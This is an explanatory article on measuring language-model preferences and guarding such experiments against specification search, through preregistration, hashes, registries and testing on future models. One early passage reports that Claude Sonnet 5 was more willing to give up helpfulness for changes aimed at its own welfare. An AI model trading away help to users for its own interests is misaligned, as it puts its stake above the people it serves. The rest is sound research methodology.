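# Preregistered predictions, checked scenarios and pilot runs in language-model preference experiments

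## What is a language-model preference experiment, and how can its result go wrong?

In a language-model preference experiment, researchers ask a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, to choose between options, and infer from its answers what it favours. The options might be two tasks, two cities, or continuing a conversation and leaving it. Researchers run these experiments partly for safety, since a model that favours some causes over others might give better help to people who support those causes, and partly because some of them think AI systems could have interests that deserve moral weight.

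In these experiments, "preference" means only a pattern of choice. A model that picks the poem over the spreadsheet in 80 of 100 runs prefers the poem in this sense. The pattern doesn't show whether the model enjoys or wants anything, or whether it has any inner experience. It might come from associations in the model's training text, or the model might be playing a character and answering as that character would.

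### The main designs

In the simplest design, a researcher shows the model two tasks and asks which it would rather do. *Task Preferences*, an online summary of tests on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs and that a task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted the model's choices. With enough pairs, a researcher can turn the choices into a ranking. A common method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a score s and assumes that option i beats option j with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)), so two options with equal scores each win half the time. The researcher then looks for the scores that best fit the observed choices. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use much the same idea.

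A choice between two tasks does not show how much a model would give up to get the one it prefers, so researchers vary the stakes. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a game in which the model's stated goal was to score points, but either the best-scoring option carried a "pain" penalty or a lower-scoring one carried a "pleasure" reward. The experimenters varied the intensity of the penalty or reward and looked for a level at which most answers switched. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each had at least one such threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity, so the game did not show how they would trade points against different amounts of pain. Anthropic tests how models weigh helping the user against their own circumstances. It reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 chose helpfulness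 somewhat more readily than earlier models. It found Claude Sonnet 5 more willing to give up helpfulness for changes aimed at its own welfare.

Researchers can also collect ratings without pairing the options, by having the model score each task, rank a whole list, or divide a sum of money among the options. This is quick, but some ratings amount to the model's report about itself. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 repeatedly asked the company to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

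Other experiments give the model a way to leave. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, compared three: a tool the model can call to end the conversation, a fixed string it can output, and an inserted question asking whether it wants to leave. They had three models continue real conversations from public collections, and the models left between 0.28% and 32% of them, depending on the model and the method. Those figures are probably too high. The conversations came from other models, which may inflate the rate up to fourfold, and about 22% of the exits under the inserted question were false alarms. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues put the range at 0.06% to 7%, so the rate still varied more than a hundredfold across models and methods.

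### A two-task example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is more likely to take on a task that would help more people. She writes a set of scenarios, which are made-up situations that she shows to the model. Each scenario offers two tasks, A and B. In one, A is proofreading a club newsletter and B is tidying up a bus timetable. Every scenario has two versions, identical except for an added sentence in one saying that B will help more people than A. These versions are the experiment's two conditions, which differ only in what the researcher changes on purpose.

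Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same scenario can draw A on one run and B on the next. A further run of the same scenario, on the same model with the same settings, is a repeat. If the model picks B in 4 of 10 repeats of the plain version and in 7 of 10 repeats of the version with the extra sentence, the change for that scenario is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The researcher averages these changes over all her scenarios:

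D = (1/n) × Σ (rate of choosing B with the sentence − rate of choosing B without it)

where n is the number of scenarios. D is the endpoint, the exact quantity on which she will judge her prediction. A value near zero would mean that the sentence made no difference overall, though it could hide scenarios that moved in opposite directions. More repeats pin down the change for the newsletter and the timetable more closely. They reveal nothing about any other pair of tasks, and she wants a conclusion about such choices in general.

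### What measured preferences predict

A model's pattern of choices in an artificial quiz is of little interest unless it bears on what the model does elsewhere. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether it does. They used five leading models, which they did not name, and 72 entities to which a user might donate. Each model chose between the entities in all 2,556 possible pairs five times, with the order of the two options balanced. Each also ranked 36 of the entities directly. The two methods produced nearly the same order in every model, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 would be an identical order).

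The team then asked the models to advise a user on which of two entities to give money to. All five models' recommendations closely matched their earlier preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low. This evidence is strong, but it comes from a task close in content to the original question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to bring in their own leanings.

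Slama and colleagues also tested whether the models' preferences affected their performance on unrelated work. The models answered reading-comprehension questions from the BoolQ test after a prompt telling them that correct answers would earn a donation for a particular entity. Two of the five models did slightly better for entities they preferred. One tended to do worse for them, though the difference was significant on only one of the two sets of questions, and two showed no relation. For the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 extra correct answers in 9,427. On a scale the researchers had fixed beforehand, an effect in two models counted as weak evidence of a general pattern. Longer tasks in which the models used software tools showed no effect, but those tests covered only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

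So measured preferences can be stable and can predict some behaviour. But this study tested stability by comparing two ways of asking that the same team chose, with settings that kept the models' reasoning to a minimum.

### The same choice in another format

One of those settings is whether the model is forced to choose. In one comparison, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks from the same set of twelve, under two formats. Ten tasks came from Anthropic's earlier work and ranged from writing a short poem to designing a lethal virus; the other two were "do nothing" and "do anything you like". In the free-text format, the model could write anything, including a refusal to pick either task, and GPT-4.1 nano read the reply and recorded the choice. The forced-choice format accepted only one of the two options.

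Bradley–Terry scores, with "do nothing" fixed at zero, had the same sign for every task in both models and both formats. Their sizes often differed considerably between formats, and for some tasks the margins of error did not overlap. Part of the reason is that the models frequently declined to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, which left few data on the tasks they disliked most. Forced choice supplies the missing data, but through choices the model would not otherwise have made. Free text also lets a model reason before it answers, which may change its choice, and the comparison cannot separate these causes. A researcher who wanted to report that Haiku finds one task much worse than another could get a larger or smaller gap by switching format, and could defend either format.

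Researchers can also choose among many wordings. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) lists fifty ways to ask a single comparison question, such as which of two options the model favours, finds more appealing or would select. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes an experiment with five wordings for each pair of values, and a variant that adds "equal preference" and "depends / cannot decide" to the two original answers. In the two-task example, adding those options could by itself change D, because the model would choose them in some cases where it chose B under forced choice, perhaps more often in one condition than in the other.

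Some choices in an experiment's design affect the result more than others. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reran an experiment on preferences between countries with paraphrased prompts, collecting 63,000 answers per wording. Paraphrasing shifted the results far less than changing the context did, such as asking for a news article instead of a Reddit post. This comparison used only one model, Llama-3.3-70B, chosen for its sensitivity to context. The language of the prompt can also matter. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), translating 18 dilemmas into English moved the choice rates of eight models by about 20 percentage points on average, although the models' positions relative to one another changed less.

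### Specification search

A specification is one full set of choices about the model, prompt, settings, rule for reading answers, exclusions and analysis. Specification search means trying several specifications and reporting only those that gave the result the researchers wanted.

A researcher can produce a misleading result without acting in bad faith. Suppose the researcher in the two-task example runs her scenarios and finds no change. She reads the answers and sees that the model often declines to choose, so she switches to forced choice, but she still finds no change. She then notices that the sentence about helping more people comes at the end, where it might have little effect, and moves it up. Now the rate of choosing B rises by 12 points, the result is statistically significant, and she writes it up. Each change was sensible, but she looked for reasons to make changes only while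 the results disappointed her. If the first run had shown a rise, she would have left the sentence at the end. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths. They argue that a researcher who runs only one analysis on each set of data can still have a multiple-testing problem, because she would have made different choices if the data had been different.

When there is no effect, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of an effect that does not exist, the chance of no false positives is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 64%, and it already exceeds 50% with 14 tests.

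Independent tests would require fresh scenarios and fresh answers for every specification, which is rare. Two rules for interpreting the same thousand answers will agree on nearly all of them, so the second rule adds little chance of a false positive. Twenty identical tests have the same 5% risk as a single test. Most searches fall between these extremes. If the test statistics are normally distributed and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, twenty two-sided tests have about a 42% chance of producing at least one false positive. At a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about 16%. These figures assume that the researcher stops at twenty tests. The risk can rise further if the researcher continues until a test gives a positive result, and a reader who sees only that final test cannot tell how many came before it or how similar they were.

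### How many choices there are

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) sorts the experimenter's choices into seven groups. The right-hand column of the table applies each group to the two-task example.

| Group | Choices that Vaccaro lists | How a search could use them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Family, version, randomness settings, limit on output length | Running five models and reporting the two that moved towards B |
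| Surroundings | Memory, tools, what goes into the standing instructions | Moving the sentence about helping people into the standing instructions because it works better there |
| Prompt | Wording, worked examples, amount of context, order of instructions | Rephrasing "will help more people" until the choices shift |
| Design | Tasks, scenarios, number of samples | Dropping the bus timetable after it went the wrong way |
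| Reading of answers | Parsing, refusals, retries, validity rules | Counting "either is fine, perhaps B" as B |
| Analysis | Outcome measure, averaging, statistical test, exclusions | Counting the scenarios that rose instead of averaging the changes |
| Reporting | Selective reporting, undisclosed pilots, hypotheses made up after the results | Presenting an effect found only in cooking tasks as the original prediction |

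Psychologists face many of the same temptations, but each new attempt costs them weeks and payments to participants. Standard tests of model ability are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Vaccaro's point is that experiments on AI agents combine the low cost with the freedom: another configuration takes seconds and pennies. (Whether cheapness makes preregistration, a dated plan that researchers record before collecting data, more necessary or pointless is in dispute; Vaccaro thinks more necessary and offers a template for it.)

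To show how far the choices can move a result, she ran a simulation on anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned beforehand to pull an estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three framings in the standing instructions, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 specifications. For each she computed an index on which zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. The results ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check, even though most of the other analyses would give a different result.

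The simulation shows that the choices open to an experimenter can lead to opposite conclusions, but not how often they would. Some of the spread in the estimates presumably reflects real differences in anchoring across the nine models and five questions. But noise alone would put the highest and lowest of the 2,430 estimates far apart, even if the true effect were the same everywhere. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor.

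### Error rates where human labels exist

Counting wrong conclusions requires an independent standard of what is right. Such a standard exists in a neighbouring field, where social scientists use language models to label texts, for instance as left- or right-wing, and then test whether two groups of texts differ. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labelling tasks that already had human labels, had 18 models redo them with five to seven prompts each, and ran 2,361 hypothesis tests on the results. The human labels were the standard, so a conclusion counted as wrong when it differed from the one they supported.

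That happened in about 31% of cases with the best models and about half with the smallest. Each figure is the average of two error rates, one for cases where the human labels showed a difference and one for cases where they showed none. Random conclusions would score about 62%. These are the risks for a researcher who simply picks a reasonable model and prompt. GPT-4o, among the most accurate of the 18 models, still produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, while a reader would expect 5%. Errors were most frequent when the result was close to the threshold of significance.

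A researcher who deliberately searches for a wrong result is far more likely to get one. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Restricting the search to the seven best models lowered this to 69.7%. In 68.3% of the cases with a true difference, some combination reversed its direction. Yet the style of prompt, such as whether it was detailed or included worked examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation in errors that the team's statistical model could explain. No style of prompt reliably prevents errors, but someone who tries enough combinations will usually find one that errs in the desired direction.

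These percentages do not transfer directly to preference experiments, because Baumann and colleagues studied models as measuring instruments, whereas in a preference experiment the model is the thing under study. Their results apply most closely to the step where a second model reads free-text answers and records the choice, as GPT-4.1 nano did for GPT-5 mini and Haiku. A researcher can check that step by reading a sample of the answers. She cannot check the choices in the same way, because no human label gives the true rate at which a model prefers the bus timetable. A misleading specification can therefore lead to a wrong conclusion even when the data are clean and correctly recorded.

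## What must be written down before data collection?

A preregistration limits specification search by fixing one specification, and the prediction it will test, before any data exist. To work, it must be complete enough that a stranger given the document and the model's raw answers could reach the verdict without making any decisions. If it doesn't specify how to treat an answer such as "both sound fine", the researcher could decide after seeing which reading helps her.

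### Turning a hunch into a prediction

The researcher in the two-task example starts with a hunch that the model will care about helping more people. No result could contradict this hunch as stated. The model might choose B more often, mention other people when it explains its choice, or put more work into B, and she could take any of these as caring. If it did none of these, she could still say that the model cared but the prompt failed to bring it out.

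To make the hunch testable she ties it to her endpoint D, the average change in the rate of choosing B when she adds the sentence. Her frozen prediction, fixed in a form that she can score and cannot change unnoticed, might read:

> In these 200 scenarios, adding the sentence that B will help more people than A will raise the model's rate of choosing B. Our best estimate of D is 0.08. We put the chance that the measured D falls between 0.01 and 0.15 at 80%, and the chance that the result supports the prediction at 70%. The result supports the prediction if D is at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval lies above zero. It counts against the prediction if the whole interval lies below 0.05. Any other result is inconclusive.

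Because the prediction has a direction, she cannot claim success if the choices shift towards A. The minimum of 0.05 prevents her from counting a rise of 0.01 as a success, even though it would be statistically significant in a large enough experiment. She chose 0.05 rather than 0.03 based on her own judgement about what matters, and she should give her reasons. The 80% range is her forecast of D, written before the run, while the confidence interval will be calculated from the data. A forecast range of −0.5 to 0.5 would be uninformative because almost any result would fall within it.

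If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.27 across scenarios, the confidence interval with 200 scenarios extends about 0.04 either side of D. A measured D of 0.07 would then support the prediction, 0.03 would be inconclusive, and zero would count against it. With only 20 scenarios, the interval would extend about 0.13 either side, and only a D below roughly −0.08 would count against the prediction. A small experiment can therefore make a prediction hard to refute, even when the decision rule looks strict.

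### The rest of the specification

The table shows the other entries in her registration. Its right-hand column gives a change that she could otherwise make after seeing the answers.

| Entry | What she writes | Later change it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Full version name, means of access, dates of the run | Moving to another version because the first showed no effect |
| Prompts | Every word of both versions of all 200 scenarios, plus any standing instructions | Strengthening "will help more people" to "will save lives" |
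| Sampling settings | Temperature (the randomness setting) at 1, reasoning off, a fixed limit on answer length | Adjusting randomness or room to think until the choices shift |
| Endpoint | The formula for D | Switching to the model's stated reasons, or to a subset of tasks |
| Parsing | Only a bare "A" or "B" counts as a choice | Reading vague answers generously in one condition |
| Refusals | They stay in the total and count as not choosing B; no second attempt | Asking again until the model picks B |
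| Exclusions | She drops a scenario only if technical failures leave fewer than 8 answers to either version | Finding fault only with scenarios that moved towards A |
| Sample size | 200 scenarios, 10 repeats of each version, 4,000 answers, then stop | Stopping on a good day, or adding data after a bad one |
| Statistical test | A t-based 95% interval for the mean of the 200 changes | Trying several tests and keeping the kindest |
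| Decision rule | The three outcomes above | Moving the bar for success |

The first entry should identify the exact version of the model. Vaccaro wants researchers to write "gpt-4-0125-preview", for instance, instead of "GPT-4". A provider can alter a model's behaviour without changing its name, so she also asks for the access date and encourages researchers to log every input and output. Researchers who download a model and run it themselves can record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's files, along with any compression they applied.

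The registration has to include the prompts word for word, because a summary such as "we told the model that B helps more people" would fit many different prompts. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a study in which models' moral judgements shifted substantially when the label "(A)" replaced "Case 1". If a second model reads the answers and records the choices, the registration should also include that model's version, its prompt and a rule for answers it cannot classify.

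The rule for counting refusals can double the measured effect. Suppose that out of every 100 answers to the plain version, 40 choose B, 40 choose A and 20 refuse. With the added sentence, 45 choose B, 30 choose A and 25 refuse. If refusals count as not choosing B, the rate of B rises from 40% to 45%. If the researcher leaves refusals out, it rises from 50% to 60%. Both rules are defensible. The first measures how often the model chooses B across all answers, and the second measures how often it chooses B when it doesn't refuse. The researcher has to decide which one she wants to measure before she sees which gives the larger effect.

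The entry for the statistical test also defines what counts as one observation. Lin asks researchers to define this unit in advance and warns against treating dependent observations as independent. If a model gives the same answer in all ten repeats of a scenario, those ten answers provide only as much information as one, but a test on all 4,000 answers would count them as ten independent observations and give too narrow an interval. The researcher therefore computes one change per scenario and runs the test on those 200 values. Lin also asks for a multiplicity plan, a rule for handling several tests. If the researcher has a second prediction, such as a larger effect for medical tasks, she can name D as the primary endpoint or split the 5% error rate between the two tests.

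One objection is that a single specification is arbitrary, because even a careful registration of one wording tests only that wording. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests that researchers can register a set of specifications with a rule for combining them. A researcher might place the added sentence at the beginning, in the middle and at the end, define D as the average over the three placements, and commit to reporting the result for each. This requires more runs, but readers learn far more from it than from three placements that she picked from six after seeing the results.

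The researcher can still look at anything else in the data if she labels it as exploratory analysis, which can suggest hypotheses but does not test them. If she finds a mistake in the preregistration, she can file an amendment, a dated change that she discloses in the final report.

### Scoring a stated probability

The researcher gave a 70% chance that the result would support her prediction. After the run she can score this forecast with the Brier score,

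(f − o)²

where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the result supports her prediction, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, which includes an inconclusive result, she scores 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

Exaggerating does not help a forecaster in the long run. If the event's true probability is p, the average score of someone who states f is

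p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. The second is zero only when f equals p, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe.

On a single prediction, however, a forecaster who exaggerates often gets a better score. Suppose the true probability is 60%, a careful forecaster says 60% and a rash one says 95%. The event happens six times in ten, and when it does, the rash forecaster gets the better score, 0.0025 against 0.16. Over many predictions the rash forecaster does worse, averaging 0.36 against 0.24, but it takes about 30 independent predictions before the expected gap reaches two standard errors. If the rash forecaster said 70% instead, it would take nearly 400. Several predictions about one model and one set of scenarios are far from independent, because a quirk of the scenarios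 could make them all come true together.

The score from one experiment is therefore almost no evidence of whether the researcher is a good forecaster. The probability is still worth writing down, because it shows readers how confident she was and stops her from later remembering a 50% guess as a certainty. Her 80% range is worth writing down for the same reasons, although it would take many experiments to check whether about 80% of her ranges contained the measured value.

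### Fixing the interpretation

A registration can fix every number and still leave the researcher free to decide what the numbers mean. Suppose D comes out at 0.01, with an interval from about −0.03 to just under 0.05. By her rule, this counts against the prediction. She could conclude that the number of people a task helps has little effect on the model's choices. But she could also keep her hunch by writing that the model already assumed both tasks were worthwhile, or that the added sentence was too vague to be believed. A rise would be just as open to interpretation, because the model might favour helping people or might take the sentence as a hint about which task the user wants done.

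*Do large language models reproduce human context effects in consumer choice?* is a study protocol that addresses this problem by also specifying in advance how the results will be interpreted. A context effect is a change in an option's appeal caused by the options shown with it, as when a mid-priced camera sells better beside a very expensive one. The researchers plan to measure each effect in people and in several models, using identical choices. They will record how often a model's effects go in the same direction as people's, how much they differ in size, and whether they tend to be larger or smaller. They will then classify the models, from those that closely match people to those whose effects go in the opposite direction.

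Results for many effects and models could support many interpretations. The protocol therefore lists seven overall patterns the results might form and assigns one interpretation to each. After the run, the researchers will report the interpretation assigned to the pattern that matches their results. They published the protocol before collecting any data, so it is not yet known whether the results will fit one of the seven. The method also needs numerical boundaries between the patterns. Without them, a mixed result could fit two patterns, and the researchers would have to choose an interpretation after seeing the data.

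In the two-task example, the researcher could register how she will interpret each of her three outcomes. If the result supports the prediction, she will write that the sentence moved this model's choices towards B in scenarios like these, and that her design cannot distinguish a preference for helping people from a response to a hint. If the result counts against the prediction, she will write that any average rise is probably smaller than 0.05, and she will not blame the wording. If the result is inconclusive, she will write that the experiment was too small to tell.

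When she writes these readings out, she may find the first one disappointing. She wanted to learn about helping people, and even her best possible result would not rule out the hint explanation. She can fix this before the run by adding a third version of each scenario, in which the extra sentence recommends B for an unrelated reason, such as its being the more popular task. She would then register two more readings. An equal rise under both sentences would suggest a general response to recommendations, and a clearly larger rise under the sentence about helping would suggest something specific to helping.

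### Three published templates

Vaccaro designed her template for experiments like this one, and most of the entries in the table above follow it. Researchers also declare which analyses are confirmatory, record the history of their pilot runs and attest that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that the attestation depends on their honesty. Registering scenarios also does not correct errors in them. A researcher can register 200 scenarios word for word with factual errors in half of them.

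*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a protocol for evaluating any AI system, from a face-recognition tool to a general-purpose model. Its six phases are goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Evaluators preregister at the end of the third phase, publicly or privately, and explain any departures from the plan at the end of the sixth. The first phase separates the project's purpose from its technical objective, because a team that starts by asking what to measure may never establish why it is measuring it.

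This breadth makes PREP-Eval looser than Vaccaro's template at the points where specification search happens. Pilot tests come after the preregistration and may lead to changes in the protocol. The analysis phase begins with a first look at the data, after which evaluators may adjust the analysis plan. They must document these changes, but readers have to judge how much each one depended on the results. Carro and colleagues also don't explain how to build a new evaluation tool when existing ones are unsuitable, which is most of the work in a preference experiment with its own scenarios. They advise against using the protocol for purely exploratory work, for routine evaluations and under very short deadlines, and think it is most valuable where the results will serve as evidence, as in an audit. Of their six worked examples, five apply the protocol to existing studies and one is hypothetical.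 The examples show that people can fill in the forms, but not that doing so changes what evaluators report.

*GUIDE-LLM* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) is a reporting checklist of what behavioural and social scientists should disclose when they use language models for any purpose, from translating interviews to studying the models themselves. Its items include the exact model version, the settings, the prompts, the processing of answers and any financial ties to AI companies. It has no item for hypotheses, the statistical test or the decision rule, so a researcher could try many specifications, present the most favourable one as a planned test, and still complete every item truthfully.

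One checklist item would expose part of that search by asking researchers who refined their prompts to describe the changes and state whether they had planned them or made them in response to interim outputs. Memory is unreliable on such points, and the accompanying guide, *How to use GUIDE-LLM*, recommends filling in the checklist during the study. For the two-task experiment, Vaccaro's template is the best one to use before the run, and GUIDE-LLM is a useful supplement for the write-up.

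### Do detailed templates restrict researchers more?

*Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template* compares 103 preregistrations that used PRP-QUANT, an extensive template for quantitative studies in psychology, with 52 that used the standard template of the Open Science Framework (OSF), a widely used public repository. The researchers gave a preregistration a higher score when it left fewer choices open. As they had predicted, the PRP-QUANT preregistrations scored significantly higher. Among these, the 29 that had gone through peer review also scored higher than the 74 that had not.

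The form may be only part of the reason. Nobody assigned the templates at random, and people who choose a long form or submit their plan to reviewers are probably more careful already. A good form also doesn't guarantee that authors will disclose changes to their plan. Of the 19 published articles that the researchers could compare with their preregistrations, 14 contained undisclosed departures from the plan. The sample is small, and the true share could be anywhere from about half to nine in ten. Even at the low end, readers need to check a detailed plan to know whether authors followed it.

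### Forecasts and claims of surprise

Researchers often call their findings surprising, and findings about what a language model prefers are easy to present this way. A frozen prediction shows only what the researcher expected. To find out what other informed people expect, she could show colleagues the scenarios and the endpoint before the run and collect their forecasts of D. If they expect about 0.10 on average and the result is 0.09, the finding confirms what they already believed and isn't surprising, though it may well be worth publishing.

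A missed forecast means less when similar forecasts are often wrong. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues tested 15 language models and human experts on 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts answered about 20% correctly, and the models between 14% and 26%. The models did better on multiple-choice questions than on questions with numerical answers. They included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, so the best current scores may be higher.

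If experts are wrong four times out of five, a result that contradicts their forecast is weak evidence of a surprise. But the experts could tell which questions they were likely to get right. They were right about 80% of the time on questions they judged predictable, and about 5% of the time on those they judged impossible to predict without running the experiment. A result that contradicts a forecast on a question they judged predictable is therefore much better evidence of a surprise. The models' reported confidence was not a reliable guide to their accuracy, since they were right only about 20% of the time even when it was very high. A researcher who collects forecasts should therefore ask people how predictable they think the outcome is, and should give little weight to a model's answer to the same question unless someone has tested that model's confidence against real outcomes.

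Forecasts of how well language models will do on tests have been more accurate. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026) stripped the names and scores from published results, leaving descriptions of the task and set-up. A forecaster had to predict each score, on a scale from 0 to 100, from the description alone. On 1,523 results from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a mean absolute error of 14.6 points. Predicting the average score of the whole set every time would have given an error of 23.0 points, so GPT-5's error was a little over a third lower. The baseline is demanding because nobody could have known that average in advance.

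Park and colleagues also asked six graduate students and a professor, all specialists in the field, to forecast 20 results each. Their average error was 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 for the constant guess and worse than the 13.6 for GPT-5 on the same items. Seven people are too few to show what the best human forecasters could do. GPT-5's reported confidence was somewhat useful, unlike that of the models in SciPredict. Its error fell to 9.9 points on the forecasts it was most confident about.

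Neither study included preference experiments, and the quantity to forecast would be different. D is a difference between two conditions, so an error that affects both equally would cancel out. But the researcher expects D to be only 8 percentage points, so a forecaster who missed by 14.6 points would often get the direction wrong. She can include a model's forecast alongside her colleagues' forecasts, but only as one more opinion.

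She would also have to keep the model from seeing the answer, which matters most when she repeats a published experiment. When Park and colleagues first gave GPT-5 its ordinary web search, the model frequently found the papers whose results it was supposed to predict, so they switched to a search tool that excluded those papers.

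## How can a reader verify that the predictions came first?

A reader who opens the registration after the two-task experiment finds a prediction, a decision rule and a date. To rely on them, the reader has to accept that the file hasn't changed since the researcher froze it, that it existed by its stated date, and that she had seen no relevant data by then. Ordinary software can show that the file is unchanged, and an outside party can vouch for its date, but no tool can show what data she had already seen.

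### Hashes, commits, pushes and registries

A researcher can save her prediction, scenarios and decision rule in one file and run SHA-256 on it. This standard public procedure turns any file into a string of 64 characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing even one digit in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If she gives a reader the hash before the run and publishes the file afterwards, the reader can recompute the hash from the file and check that it matches. She has to share the hash before the run because it contains no date, and if she keeps it to herself, she can edit the file and compute a new one.

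Git, a program for tracking versions of files, records the order in which versions were saved. Each saved snapshot, called a commit, has an identifier that git computes from the files, the author's name, the date and the identifier of the commit before it. Changing a file in an old commit would change the identifiers of all later commits, so a reader who trusts the latest identifier can trust the sequence behind it. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from the clock on the researcher's computer, which she can set to any day. She can also rebuild the whole history on her own machine. If a single commit contains both a threshold and the results it was used to judge, the history doesn't show which came first.

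If a researcher pushes her commits to a public server such as GitHub, other people can copy them and the hosting company can record when they arrived. That record, or a dated copy held by someone else, proves that the commits existed by that date. The date shown beside each commit still comes from her own computer's clock. She can also overwrite or delete the public history later, and a reader may not notice unless somebody kept a copy.

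A third-party registry removes most of these weaknesses. The registries OSF and AsPredicted put their own date on each registration and keep a version that the researcher can't quietly edit. The reader then has to trust the registry, rather than the researcher, about the file and its date.

She could still have collected all 4,000 answers on Monday, written a prediction to fit them on Tuesday, registered it on Wednesday and run the experiment again on Thursday. The registry's date would be correct, and Thursday's answers would be new. She could publish her usage records from the model's provider, but they would not cover a second account. A reader usually has only her word that she didn't do this, as in the attestation that Vaccaro's template asks for.

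### Three freezes from 2026

*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) relied on local records to date its predictions. The study had a group of 32 copies of a small language model exchange messages about a factual claim, and observed whether they settled on the right answer. Fukushima wrote each prediction to a file before collecting the data it concerned, and recorded the file's timestamp and SHA-256 hash in the project's repository. The paper acknowledges that no third-party registry was involved, so a reader can check that each file still matches its hash but has to trust Fukushima for the date.

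The main prediction, dated 23 August, was that groups would stop getting stuck on the wrong answer once each member read, on average, fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31 members' messages. Under the rule in the file, the prediction held only if the wrong answer won in under 20% of runs that started with few correct members. Over 1,414 runs, this rate fell only from 98% to 75% as members read less, so the prediction failed. The failure is some evidence that the date is genuine, since someone backdating a prediction would have little reason to choose a wrong one.

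That reasoning doesn't cover the later predictions. Fukushima traced the failure to the wording of the claims, which pushed the model towards one answer before it had read any messages. Predictions that allowed for this fitted the results well, but Fukushima computed them after the group runs and acknowledges that they were not registered in advance. A reader also needs to check what a file froze as well as when, because a file dated 27 August froze the rule for choosing eight further claims, while the published predictions for those claims come from a later estimation procedure.

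In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) looked for where in a model's network it writes a wrong plus or minus sign during a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose their targets and pass marks, froze both in git, and only then scored 2,253 held-out cases, which they had set aside from all the earlier work. The results passed 23 of 29 checks, and the team reported the six misses. A freeze like this is most convincing when the team pushes it to a public server before the held-out run, because the server then provides an independent date. Even so, outside companies may have no record of an earlier look, because these were open models, which a team can run on its own machines.

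Xu and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed log in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, which reports four studies of harnesses (the prompts, settings and parsing rules around a model). They give the times of the first three freezes to the second, and for the third study they also give the commit and the start of the file's SHA-256 hash. If outsiders could not see a commit in a team's own repository at the time, they have only the team's word for its date. For the fourth study, Xu and Chen added a registration on OSF, which doesn't have this weakness.

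Yet the fourth study is the one they downgraded, reporting all its results as descriptive, because they had not committed the hashes of the exact model requests before the first call on the replication data. An outside date covers only what is in the registered file, and those hashes were missing from it.

Xu and Chen also disclose what they had seen before each freeze, which is more useful to a reader than a timestamp precise to the second. From a pilot on 700 items, they already knew the likely direction of the results for two of the first study's four hypotheses. After seeing the pilot results, they twice changed which comparisons would count as primary for one of those two. They designed the third study to test a pattern they had noticed in the second. None of this is improper, but it means that earlier results informed some of the predictions they froze before collecting the test data.

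### Why a released model weakens preregistration

In a study of people, the answers don't exist until participants give them, and collecting them early would take time and money and leave traces. A released language model, however, can produce answers at any time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives this as the reason ordinary preregistration fails to protect such research. (P-hacking is trying different specifications in search of a statistically significant result.) A researcher can try fifty prompts on the model, register the one that worked, and run it again. The second run will probably succeed too, because she picked the prompt for its effect on this model. An outsider who repeats the registered procedure may get the same answers and mistake them for a successful replication.

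Thomas and colleagues propose to confirm the result on a model that does not exist yet. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Develop the experiment on current models and settle every detail.
2. Preregister the whole specification, including which future models will qualify and how to choose among them.
3. Wait for the first qualifying model released after the registration.
4. Run the registered analysis on that model.

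A researcher who registers her predictions before a model is released can't have seen its answers, unless she had early access. The release date is public and outside her control, so it provides evidence of this that a hash or a registry cannot. Xu and Chen call registration before release a stronger standard than their own, because their freeze fixed the rules but didn't prevent earlier tuning to a particular model.

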